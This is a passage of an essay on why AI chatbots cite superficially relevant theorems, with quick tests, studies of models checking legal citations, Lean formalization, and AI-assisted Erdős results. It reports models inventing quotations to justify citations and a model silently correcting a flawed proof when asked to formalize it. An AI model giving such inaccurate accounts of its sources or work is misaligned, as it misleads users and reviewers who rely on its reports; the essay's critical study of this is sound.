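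Professional philosophers have gotten this step wrong. In 1961 J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines. He claimed that for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true but that people can see to be true. The usual reply is that people can see this only if they know the machine is consistent, and there is little reason to think they always could. According to the encyclopedia, there is wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

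### Say what now follows

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is superficially relevant to whether an organisation can understand itself. Even if the organisation's policies formed a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, the theorem would show only that the policies could not prove their own consistency.

Now suppose the question is "Can Peano arithmetic prove its own consistency?" Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a statement is one of them is routine, and it contains more than enough arithmetic. F is Peano arithmetic, and the usual Cons(F) is suitable. So by the theorem, the answer is no, unless Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The same answer applies to every other theory that meets the conditions, and the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sums up the theorem in almost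 these words.

Nobody could have given that answer in the summer of 1930. Gödel had begun that year by trying to use arithmetic to prove the consistency of a stronger theory. John von Neumann heard about the first incompleteness theorem that September, worked out the second himself, and wrote to Gödel about it in November, but Gödel had already submitted it for publication.

Gödel once connected his theorems with self-understanding. In a 1951 lecture, quoted in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge* (Fano and Graziani, 2011), he considered whether the human mind, in pure mathematics, is equivalent to a finite machine. Such a machine, he said, would be "unable to understand completely its own functioning." This is much closer to the chatbot's claim, but it assumes that the mind is equivalent to such a machine, a premise the chatbot left out. It also uses "understand"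 narrowly. The mind would lack mathematical certainty that all the propositions in question are true, but it might still have good empirical evidence that they are.

To use Gödel's remark, the chatbot would have to argue that all the mathematics an organisation's members could ever establish comes from one finite set of rules. Gödel was inclined to reject the equivalent premise about the mind, and he recognised that his theorems didn't settle it. Even if the premise were true, the conclusion wouldn't help a hospital understand why its nurses keep leaving.

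### Three quick tests

The full procedure requires some knowledge of the theorem. Three quicker tests require less, and are less reliable.

One test is to delete the citation and see whether the argument loses anything. Without the sentence about Gödel, the chatbot's answer still contains the argument that people who study their own organisation keep giving themselves more to study. That argument is real, though not conclusive, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

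This test can miss an answer made up entirely of citations, like the earlier one about arguing. Deleting the citations leaves nothing, so they appear to have supported an argument even though the answer contained none. The reader should therefore ask whether the conclusion loses support, not whether the text gets shorter.

A citation can also fail the deletion test and still be a useful hint. Suppose a planning office announces each morning whether the board will approve that day's proposal, and the board's policy is to do the opposite, so every announcement is wrong. This bears on the original question if fully understanding an organisation includes being able to announce its decisions correctly in advance. The setup resembles the self-referring sentence in Gödel's proof, and someone might think of it because the chatbot mentioned Gödel. The argument uses none of his arithmetic, so the citation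 would rightly fail the deletion test as support for the argument, even though it may have prompted the idea.

Another test is to substitute a theorem with similar vocabulary and see whether the text reads as well. Tarski's undefinability theorem is a good candidate. It says, roughly, that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. The altered answer would begin:

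> The answer is probably no. Tarski's theorem shows that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and an organisation that studies itself faces the same kind of limit.

One way to test a citation is to replace the cited theorem with another from the same field. If a sentence citing Gödel's incompleteness theorems is just as convincing with Tarski's undefinability theorem in their place, it didn't depend on what Gödel proved. An answer about whether Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency does depend on it, because Tarski's limit on defining truth doesn't directly show that the system can't prove its own consistency.

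The substitution test can fail when the reader knows neither theorem, because the altered answer about Peano arithmetic may seem to read well too. It can also lead readers to reject a good citation when either theorem would answer the question. For example, Gödel's first theorem directly shows that there are truths about whole numbers that Peano arithmetic can't prove. Tarski's theorem shows this too, assuming that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The language of arithmetic can define which sentences are provable but not which are true, so the two sets must differ.

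The last quick test is to reword the question without its keywords, ask the model in a new conversation, and see whether it gives the same citation. "Can an organisation fully understand itself?" might become "Could the people who work at a hospital find out everything about how it runs?" Without "itself", the question sounds less like one about logic and more like one to answer with interviews and spreadsheets.

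If the model no longer mentions Gödel when the question is reworded, the original wording probably prompted the citation. It is worth asking each version several times. A citation that remains may still rest only on similarity of meaning. A relevant citation may also disappear, either because the new wording changes the question or because the model fails to recall the theorem without its usual vocabulary. For example, a model asked whether the ordinary rules for whole numbers could ever lead to 0 = 1 might not mention Gödel, although his theorem limits how anyone could prove that they can't.

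### Asking a model to check

Readers who can't do any of this themselves might ask another model to do it. The most useful evidence on whether that works comes from law, where a citation is supposed to support a particular statement. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, and altered some of them in one of three ways:

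- The easy version replaces the cited case with one from an unrelated document.
- The medium version replaces it with another case cited earlier in the same document.
- The hard version keeps the right case but changes the page number.

Each model received the passage, with the citation marked, and the text of the cited page or document. It had to decide whether the citation supported the statement and explain why. Verma measured *recall*, the share of altered citations that a model caught, and the *false positive rate*, the share of genuine citations that it wrongly rejected.

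Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the easy alterations. On court opinions, they caught 74% to 93% of the medium ones but only 37% to 61% of the hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest recall on hard alterations, at 36.5%, and the lowest false positive rate, at 4.1%. GPT-4o had the highest recall, at 60.6%, but rejected more than a third of the genuine citations.

In one hard example, from a lawsuit about a Donald Trump casino, the original citation supported a legal principle about reading statements in context, but the substituted page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page, and its explanation quoted a sentence about context that does not appear there. When an alteration was missed, about two-thirds of the explanations contained similar invented support.

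Verma then tried a stricter prompt, instructing models to look for any quoted words on the page, not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic, and not to describe the page as stating something it didn't. Recall on the hard alterations rose for every model, and so did false positives. The table shows some results for court opinions.

| Model | Recall on hard alterations, before and after | False positives, before and after |
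|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% → 66.2% | 11.2% → 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made the models more suspicious in general but not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Opus 4.6 seems to have become more selective, since its recall rose by 15 points and its false positive rate by only one. Opus 4.6 still missed nearly half of the hard alterations.

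These figures probably understate what models can do now, because the newest models Verma tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some altered citations may also have supported their statements by chance. Three legal analysts agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time on a small sample of court opinions and 84% on briefs.

The medium alterations are closer to superficially relevant citations than the hard ones are, because they cite a real case that shares the document's legal vocabulary but doesn't support the statement. The hard alterations cite the right case but give the wrong page. Models did better on the medium alterations, and Opus 4.6 caught 81.2% of them.

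However, the models in this study had an easier task than a reader of the chatbot's answer, because they were given the source and a definite statement to compare with it. The sentence about Gödel contains only the vague phrase "the same kind of limit". To find the fault there, a model would have to try to build the argument connecting the theorem to the claim, and it might invent one, as GPT-5 invented a sentence about context.

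### What Lean settles

Proofs written in Lean get a much stricter check. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. It also makes the deletion test exact, because a proof that uses a lemma by name will no longer pass once someone removes the lemma. (A different proof might still manage without it.)

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. One was, in effect, that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looked the same but was false, because Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both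 conditions without containing the identity. One of three human reviewers gave this translation ten out of ten.

The best of the eight systems, an agent built on GPT-5.2, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements. Two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference was due to mistranslation. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages greatly increased its valid output, but nearly half of the additional output failed the faithfulness check.

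Newer models do far better at this. The judge accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, and a review of the 54 valid translations it rejected classified only four as mistranslations. Opus 5.5 did part of that review, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training, but mistranslation of textbook statements now seems fairly rare.

A mistranslation that makes a statement false at least has no proof. One that makes it trivially true is more dangerous, because a proof is easy to find. The instructions for a translating model in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) call this kind of failure the most common one, and forbid the model to choose definitions that make its task trivial. They add that "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." ("Sorry" is the word that marks a missing proof in Lean.)

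Proving a faithful translation of a problem can still settle the wrong question if the original wording was wrong. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion that Anh Nguyễn began, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that someone first needed to confirm that the formal statement was correct, "before everyone goes crazy". Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, without which the problem follows from a known result. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle solved the easier version within hours.

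A Lean proof also does little to verify the written argument published beside it, including its citations. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They included a bad proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the bad proof in Lean, the model returned a correct one. Lean accepts any valid proof, so a model has an incentive to replace an error instead of translating it.

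Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. Readers therefore can't rely on the Lean proof as a check on each step of the paper. This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

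Vague wording can also lead to errors. Experts who reviewed *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean, judged its translations unfaithful for 2% of correct steps and 18% of incorrect ones. In the unfaithful translations, the system had often corrected a student's small mistake so that the Lean would be valid. In other cases it had turned a student's vague statement into a stronger claim than the student seemed to intend.

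Someone formalising the question "Can an organisation fully understand itself?" could define an organisation as a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and define "fully understands itself" as "proves its own consistency". They could then produce a flawless Lean proof that no organisation fully understands itself, but all of the doubtful steps would be in the definitions. Epoch AI, a research group that requires Lean proofs in a test of models on open problems, accepts only problems whose statements can be put into formal terms, and choosing those terms is most of the difficulty in the question about organisations.

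### The cost of checking

A model can name a theorem in about a second, but a reader may need days to find out that it doesn't help. Pixton once asked a model to prove a statement using an approach he had suggested. Three of the four main steps it produced relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand those lemmas and get the model to fix them, then replaced them with a better argument of his own. Bastounis and colleagues describe their comparison of the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean version as "delicate and highly time consuming".

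A reader can save time by first comparing the theorem's conclusion with the claim it is cited to support. In the example about organisations, a reader can see that "cannot prove its own consistency" and "cannot fully understand itself" are different claims without knowing what induction is. It is also easy to ask the model how the theorem corresponds to the question, though the reader still has to judge whether the correspondence is real or made up on request.

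Automated checking also creates work, because someone has to look into every warning. Suppose a brief contains 100 citations and ten of them point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, Opus 4.6 with the stricter prompt would catch about five of the ten and wrongly reject about five of the other 90. About half of its warnings would be false alarms, and about five bad citations would remain.

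As the writing improves, a larger share of a checker's rejections are false alarms. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. When 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct, but when only 1% are bad, just 8% of its rejections are correct. The same arithmetic applies to citations, so a checker that was worth using on an older model may waste its users' time on a newer one, even though the checker is no worse.

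Checking less is sometimes better. Pixton spent a few days on a proof whose first step contained a small, useful observation that he hadn't made himself. He thinks he would have done better to note it and ignore the rest.

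## When an unexpected citation was the right one

On a Monday afternoon in April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 60 years. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he didn't know what the problem was. He sometimes gave the model open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős to see what it would come up with, and this time a single prompt produced a proof.

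The proof used a formula well known in related parts of mathematics, but nobody had thought to apply it to this type of question. Terence Tao told the magazine that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and made a "slight wrong turn at move one".

### Dividing at random

The problem is about *primitive* sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {3, 6, 10} isn't, because 3 divides 6. Give each member n a score of 1/(n log n), using the natural logarithm, and add up the scores. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member is large, the total can exceed 1 only slightly, by an amount that shrinks to zero as the members get larger. Before Price's prompt, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman had proved the best known limit, about 1.4.

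The formula uses a weight, written Λ(q), for each whole number q. The weight is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. According to the formula, the weights of all the divisors of n add up to log n. For example, the divisors of 12 with a weight above 0 are 2, 3 and 4, and their weights add up to log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12.

Dividing every weight by log n makes the weights add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Starting from 12, someone could divide by 2 with probability 28%, by 3 with probability 44%, or by 4 with probability 28%, and land on 6, 4 or 3. They could then repeat the process until they reached 1.

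Each number on such a path divides the one before it, so a path can include at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of reaching the set's members therefore can't add up to more than 1. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a corresponding process that starts at 1 and moves up by multiplying. It reaches a large number n with probability very close to 1/(n log n), the score in the conjecture, so the scores of a primitive set of large numbers can't add up to much more than 1.

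The connection is that a random path can move through the whole numbers, and a number's score is roughly the chance that the path visits it. Earlier work also used a path implicitly, but that path always divides by the largest prime factor, so 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. Its natural probabilities depend too much on the largest prime factor, and the simplest version of the argument gives a limit of about 1.78 instead of 1.

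Mathematicians use the word "chain" for a sequence in which each number divides the next, and also in "Markov chain", the name for a type of random process. Tao (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, points out that these are different uses of the word, though they fit together well here. Nothing suggests that the model found the method through the shared word, but someone who cited Markov chains only for that reason would still have cited something relevant.

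Price couldn't check the proof himself. He sent it to Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, who alerted experts. Lichtman said the raw output was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. The company Math Inc. later produced a version in Lean, and eight authors, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao, rewrote the argument. They also used the method to settle several other conjectures about primitive sets and chains of divisors.

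Another true identity might not have worked so easily. It uses only primes, and counts log 2 twice for 12 because 2 divides 12 twice. In the comments on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, mathematicians worked out a neat climbing process from it, but the process reaches numbers with repeated prime factors too rarely, so its probabilities don't match the scores. One of them, evidently Tao, wrote that the AI had in some sense been "lucky" to find the approach that worked. Another replied that there is a structural reason why Λ works so well, so it wasn't exactly luck, but suspected that some luck was involved in finding it.

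The published summary of the model's reasoning doesn't help decide this, because it never mentions Λ. It shows the model trying random chains, abandoning them, looking for counterexamples and then returning to the chains.

### Points in the plane

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought the number of pairs must fall below any fixed power of n above the first, such as n^1.01, once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample.

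*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof. The outside theory used in the proof is algebraic number theory, in particular a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich that produces infinite towers of number fields. Adding solutions of a polynomial equation to the ordinary fractions gives a number field. For example, adding i, the square root of −1, gives the numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions. This field has degree 2 because it takes two fractions to specify one of its numbers.

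Points in the plane correspond to complex numbers, and two points are one unit apart when their difference has size 1. One way to find numbers of size 1 is to factorise a prime. In the field Q(i), for example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors have the same size, so dividing the first by the second gives a number of size 1, (3 + 4i)/5.

In suitable fields of higher degree, a prime can split into many such pairs. Each pair gives a choice, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the degree. Some of this gain is lost because not every combination corresponds to a number in the field, and because the field's numbers may be spread more thinly. Both losses depend on a quantity called the discriminant. In the towers, the discriminant grows only at a fixed exponential rate, while a chosen prime keeps splitting as much as it can. Also using high powers of the factors can make the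 gain grow faster than the losses.

The result is a series of sets, each with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances among its n points, where ε is a fixed positive number. In Alon and colleagues' example, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture.

OpenAI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check the model's proof because he knew about these towers, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. He and eight other mathematicians then published the shorter version with their comments.

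The comments explain why knowing the right area of mathematics wasn't enough. Erdős's grid already consists of numbers a + bi, so other number fields are obvious to try. But Will Sawin shows that fixing any one field and taking more and more of its numbers only gives Erdős's old bound again, so this approach gives no hint that a different field would help. The model instead kept the size of the numbers bounded and let the degree of the field grow.

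Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited degree, without success. He had also considered letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He would have learned nothing from a chatbot that correctly told him algebraic number theory was relevant to the unit distance problem.

At one point, the model's own reasoning reads, "Number fields deserve a closer look." This remark names a field without a theorem, as the constructed answer about arguing did with ergodic theory, but here the model went on to examine the field more closely.

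### Half an hour with Aaronson

In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working with Freek Witteveen on a proof about quantum computing. They wanted to show that a certain method could make a quantum verification procedure only so reliable. The proof involved a large matrix whose entries changed with a number θ, and in particular its largest eigenvalue, one of the numbers that describe how much a matrix stretches things. They had to show that this eigenvalue could not start near 0 and then spend a long time extraordinarily close to 1.

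In *The QMA Singularity*, Aaronson (2025) describes an exchange with GPT-5 Thinking. After five minutes the model gave a confident answer that he could tell was wrong, and he explained how he knew. After a few rounds, and within half an hour, it suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) for every eigenvalue λ.

An eigenvalue of 0.999 contributes 1,000 to this sum, and one of 0.999999 contributes a million, so the sum makes tiny differences near 1 easy to see. The model's answer also included the fact that the sum is a rational function, roughly one polynomial divided by another, of limited degree. This connects the question about eigenvalues to known results about such functions. Aaronson and Witteveen could easily check both points without AI.

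The function was already known. One commenter recognised it as a simple version of the Stieltjes transform, a standard tool for studying random matrices. Another said that researchers had already used it for the same purpose, to control how close the largest eigenvalue gets to 1. Aaronson agreed that the suggestion "should have" been obvious, and thought that he and Witteveen would have solved the problem themselves in a week or two.

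After Aaronson posted the account, a reader named Phillip Harris suggested multiplying the numbers 1 − λ together instead, which gives 0 whenever an eigenvalue λ is exactly 1. Aaronson wrote that he and Witteveen were still checking the details, but thought the suggestion simplified their argument and solved one of their open problems.

Aaronson's objections probably helped, since they specified what the function had to avoid. But he didn't test this by asking for another answer each time without giving a reason, and the model might have reached the same function by guessing again. The objections certainly kept the earlier suggestions out of the paper.

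### A few papers about spanning trees

Pixton's search for a space of polynomials attached to a graph was a humbler success. He already had the bridge, because he knew that the space's dimension should equal the number of spanning trees. What he lacked was a paper. In August 2025 he wrote that a model had given him a few potentially relevant ones, and that they "turned out to include exactly what I wanted". (His later account says only that the search got him very close.)

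He still had to read the suggested papers, but counting spanning trees made the bad ones easier to discard. A triangle has three spanning trees, since removing any one side leaves the corners connected. A paper that attaches a two-dimensional space to a triangle therefore isn't the one he was looking for.

### From a name to an argument

Useful citations don't always look different from useless ones. The papers Pixton received came with no more argument than the chatbot's mention of Banach's theorem. They would not have helped with his question if he had not read them.

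The distance between a theorem's subject and the question also doesn't distinguish useful citations from superficially relevant ones. The formula for Λ and the question about primitive sets are both about divisors. Algebraic number theory seems further from a question about dots on a page, but writing the dots as complex numbers connects them. Both citations were surprising because of how the model used the results, not because of their subjects.

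In each of these successes, someone worked out how the cited result connected to the question, and the answer then depended on a particular property of that result. The weights of the divisors had to add up to log n to serve as probabilities, and the discriminant had to grow slowly enough for the towers to be useful. The constructed answer about arguing, by contrast, doesn't depend on what Banach proved.

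The models did different amounts of the work of connecting the cited result to the question. The OpenAI model supplied a complete proof, and Price's model supplied one that needed an expert to decipher it. Aaronson got a function and two reasons to think it would help, and Pixton had worked out the connection before he asked. A model can therefore make a useful suggestion without showing much understanding of the question, if the person asking understands it.

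### The suggestions nobody publishes

People choose which of these stories to tell. Aaronson would have had little reason to write a post about half an hour of wrong answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote a 2026 lecture in which Tao said of AI's mathematical results that "Successes are announced and failures are not." They add that this gives us the number of successes without the number of attempts.

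Even the paper on primitive sets doesn't report what share of GPT's suggestions were kept. Alexeev and colleagues say that five of its remarks came from suggestions by GPT and that they discarded "several" others, which is more than most authors disclose but not enough to calculate a rate.

No study appears to have measured how often the distant results that models suggest turn out to be useful. The closest figures are for attempts at whole problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) reports on a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes two larger efforts by Google DeepMind. Adamczewski and Bloom chose a set of hard problems in advance and tested five AIs on them, with a budget of $300 per problem.

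| Attempts | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Database of attempts, January 2026 | Erdős problems of varying difficulty | 1% to 2% solved, mostly easier ones |
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 solved, and forgotten solutions found for 9 more |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 solved |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, August 2026 | 68 | 3% solved by GPT-6 Astra, none by the other four |

Some of these successes are smaller than they look. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine successes in the May result were formal statements from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. But their own test may understate what models can do, because it required a Lean proof, and a model might have the right idea but fail to write it in Lean.

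The rates also go out of date quickly. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single new discovery. According to *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by August 2026 AI had helped solve three problems that year from well-known lists of open problems in mathematics.

These figures suggest that until recently, someone who gave a model an open problem and got back an impressive theorem had good reason to expect that the theorem wouldn't help. They don't measure how often citations are useful, though, because a failed attempt may contain a good lead and a correct proof may cite things it doesn't need.

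The problem about primitive sets is an exception. The research group Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on it ten more times, asking it not to search the internet. The commenter who is evidently Tao had asked for such an experiment, with the results reported whether good or bad. From a quick reading, he found that eight of the ten runs produced a claimed proof. Almost all of them used a random chain, but none highlighted the process based on Λ.

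The general approach came up repeatedly, so Price's success on that problem wasn't a one-in-a-thousand fluke, although finding the particular formula may have been luck. The ten runs aren't evidence about other problems, because Arb Research picked this one after a model had already solved it.

### When a bad suggestion is cheap

Suppose that only one suggestion in 50 is good. If it takes five minutes to reject a bad one, a mathematician will find a good one after about four hours, which is worthwhile if the problem has held up a project for a month. If each suggestion takes two days to check, finding a good one takes about 100 days, and the mathematician would do better to think about the problem instead.

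This is the best argument for tolerating loose suggestions. It fits Pixton's rule that models are most useful when he can easily verify what they give him. It also fits Aaronson's half hour, since he could recognise a wrong answer. But most of the chatbot exchanges of Sam Hopkins, a computer scientist who commented on Aaronson's post, began in much the same way and ended with arguments whose hidden errors took him a long time to find.

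Gowers has been working with colleagues on a way to measure how difficult a proof is, which is useful here. In his contribution to the unit distance paper, he imagines giving an expert a hint k bits long, after which the expert needs time t to reconstruct the proof. The difficulty is then something like 2^k + t, where the 2^k allows for trying every hint of that length. He thinks the unit distance proof needs fairly short hints, such as "look for a counterexample" and then a suggestion to try fields of increasing degree.

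On this view, a theorem's name is a short hint, to be judged by how long it takes to get from the name to an answer. If the citation is only superficially relevant, no amount of time is enough, because there is no argument to reconstruct. The reader has to spend some time trying before finding this out.

Checking can also take one person little effort because someone else does it. Price left the checking to Barreto and the experts, which worked out well. But Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI produced the proof, checked it and wrote it up. He doesn't expect anyone to read them.

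It makes more sense to tolerate irrelevant citations when everyone knows they are only suggestions. Pixton asked for papers to read, so an irrelevant one wasted a few minutes of his time but didn't mislead him. The person who asked when people come to agree wanted an answer, and got three theorems presented as though they answered the question. If the chatbot had offered them as things that might be worth looking up, they would have been fairly harmless, though still not much help.

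### Credit where none was given

In August 2026 mathematicians complained about the opposite fault, inadequate citation of relevant work. OpenAI had just published ten results, including a non-sofic group, and said in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

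One result concerned how tightly balls can be packed in very high-dimensional spaces. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. He called this research misconduct.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies group theory at Cambridge, had a milder complaint about the non-sofic group. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, so people had been making progress after all. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and blamed the publicity instead. OpenAI said it took responsibility for whether the results were correct and would make small updates to the paper. It also reworded its press release.

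Here, results that contributed a great deal to the answer got too little credit or none, whereas a superficially relevant citation credits a result that contributed nothing. We would expect both faults if a model's citations are partly separate from whatever produces its answers, as the experiments on small models suggest.

A missing citation can also hide that a question already has an answer. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced what he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

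Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, raised a similar objection. She noted that the model's paper didn't properly cite a history of closely related ideas. When people leave out earlier work, she wrote, their colleagues assume that they didn't know about it and had the idea independently. It is harder to assume that about ChatGPT, which is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work".

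## What the behaviour shows about understanding

If a student cited Banach's theorem in answer to a question about people arguing, a teacher might suspect that the student had learned the theorem's name and a sentence to go with it, but not how to use it. The same may be true of a language model, but that inference rests on several assumptions, some of which are safer for students than for models.

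### What someone who understands can do

Deep understanding here means being able to use an idea in unfamiliar cases, which includes recognising where it does not apply. Shallow understanding means being able to write fluently about the idea without being able to use it in this way.

When a reader asked what a language model would have to do to make Tsvi think that powerful AI was much closer, Tsvi replied that it would have to understand things deeply. It would find new instances of an idea, reshape the idea to fit new facts about it, and work out what new evidence implies for it.

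Ruth and Sam, the made-up pair who average their opinions, provide an example of each:

- *Finding a new instance.* Someone who has only seen Banach's theorem used on equations notices that it also applies to the gap between two opinions.
- *Reshaping an idea.* Someone thinks the theorem covers anything that settles down. Then they learn that Ruth and Sam could settle on any opinion at all, depending on where they start, and realise that the theorem needs more than settling down.
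- *Drawing out an implication.* Someone learns that Ruth and Sam cling to their starting opinions, and works out that the theorem now predicts permanent disagreement.

The philosopher Alison Hills similarly holds that understanding *why* something is true requires being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, and reach the right conclusion when the facts are slightly different. A student might know from a teacher that Ruth and Sam end up agreeing because the gap between them shrinks. A student who understands why can also work out that if each fully adopted the other's opinion in every round, the gap would stay the same size and they would never agree.

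Hills also counts the ability to give the right explanation of a fact as part of understanding. Anyone who asks a model "what explains X?" relies on that ability, and a superficially relevant citation gives reason to doubt that the model has it.

Tsvi treats abilities like these as outward signs of understanding, not as understanding itself, and wouldn't be impressed by a single good analogy. Tsvi would be more convinced if a model trained on text with every mention of angular momentum removed could answer questions about angular momentum after seeing a few examples. Tsvi admits that this test would be very expensive.

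Researchers have found an easier way to test something like the ability to reshape an idea. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models defined 20 concepts, including "game" and "expert", and revised their definitions over ten rounds of counterexamples. The definitions got longer but not better. This looks more like patching than rethinking, but nobody gave people the same task for comparison. "Game" is also a hard case, since some philosophers, including Wittgenstein, have argued that no neat definition fits everything people call a game.

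### The argument from a bad citation

Write T for the theorem and Q for the question. The teacher's suspicion, applied to a model, becomes this argument:

1. The model offers T in answer to Q, although T does not bear on Q.
2. Anyone who understood both T and Q would see that T does not bear on Q.
3. Anyone who saw this would not offer T.
4. So the model's understanding is shallow.

Even if the three premises are true, they imply only that the model fails to understand at least one of T and Q. A mathematician who has used Banach's theorem for decades, but has never thought about how people change their minds, might cite it for the question about arguing. So might an experienced mediator who has just read about it in a popular book. Their answers could be word for word the same, even though the mathematician doesn't understand arguments and the mediator doesn't understand the theorem.

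The premise that the cited theorem does not bear on the question also needs more support than a reader's first impression. An expert in number theory could easily have dismissed random chains as irrelevant to primitive sets, and would have been wrong. If the person asking only wanted things to look up, someone could sensibly offer a theorem without believing it helps.

### Whether they would see it

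A person who understood both Banach's theorem and the averaging might need to work on paper for several minutes to see that the theorem applies to the gap between the opinions, not to the opinions themselves. In conversation, the same person might say "isn't that just Banach?" and take it back later.

Someone can understand a theorem T and a question Q without yet seeing that T doesn't help answer Q. The premise that anyone who understands both would see this is more plausible if they have enough time to think. A model that answers immediately hasn't had that time.

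Partial understanding causes a similar problem. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems according to how they would solve them. The undergraduates, who had taken a course in mechanics, tended to group problems that involved the same objects, such as springs, pulleys or slopes. The PhD students tended to group problems by the principle needed to solve them. They might put a spring problem with one about a block on a slope, because conservation of energy solves both.

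The undergraduates were matching on surface features, as the chatbot appears to do when it connects "converge" with Banach. But they were partway through learning mechanics, so it would be harsh to say they understood none of it, and some may have gone on to sort problems as the PhD students did. The experiment supports the premise about experts, since the PhD students did see past the springs and slopes. It also suggests that "shallow" can describe both someone who has only heard of a theorem and someone who needs another year of practice.

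The comparison with a beginner isn't perfect, because a model can probably state Banach's theorem with every hypothesis correct, which a beginner can't. If a student could do this, we would have reason to expect some skill in using the theorem as well.

### Right definitions and wrong uses

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it (*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. They then asked it to fill in a missing word in a short poem that followed the scheme, and it chose one that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the word rhymed, it acknowledged that it didn't.

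Few people who could give the explanation would make that mistake and then spot it so easily. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that were supposedly only painted fronts.

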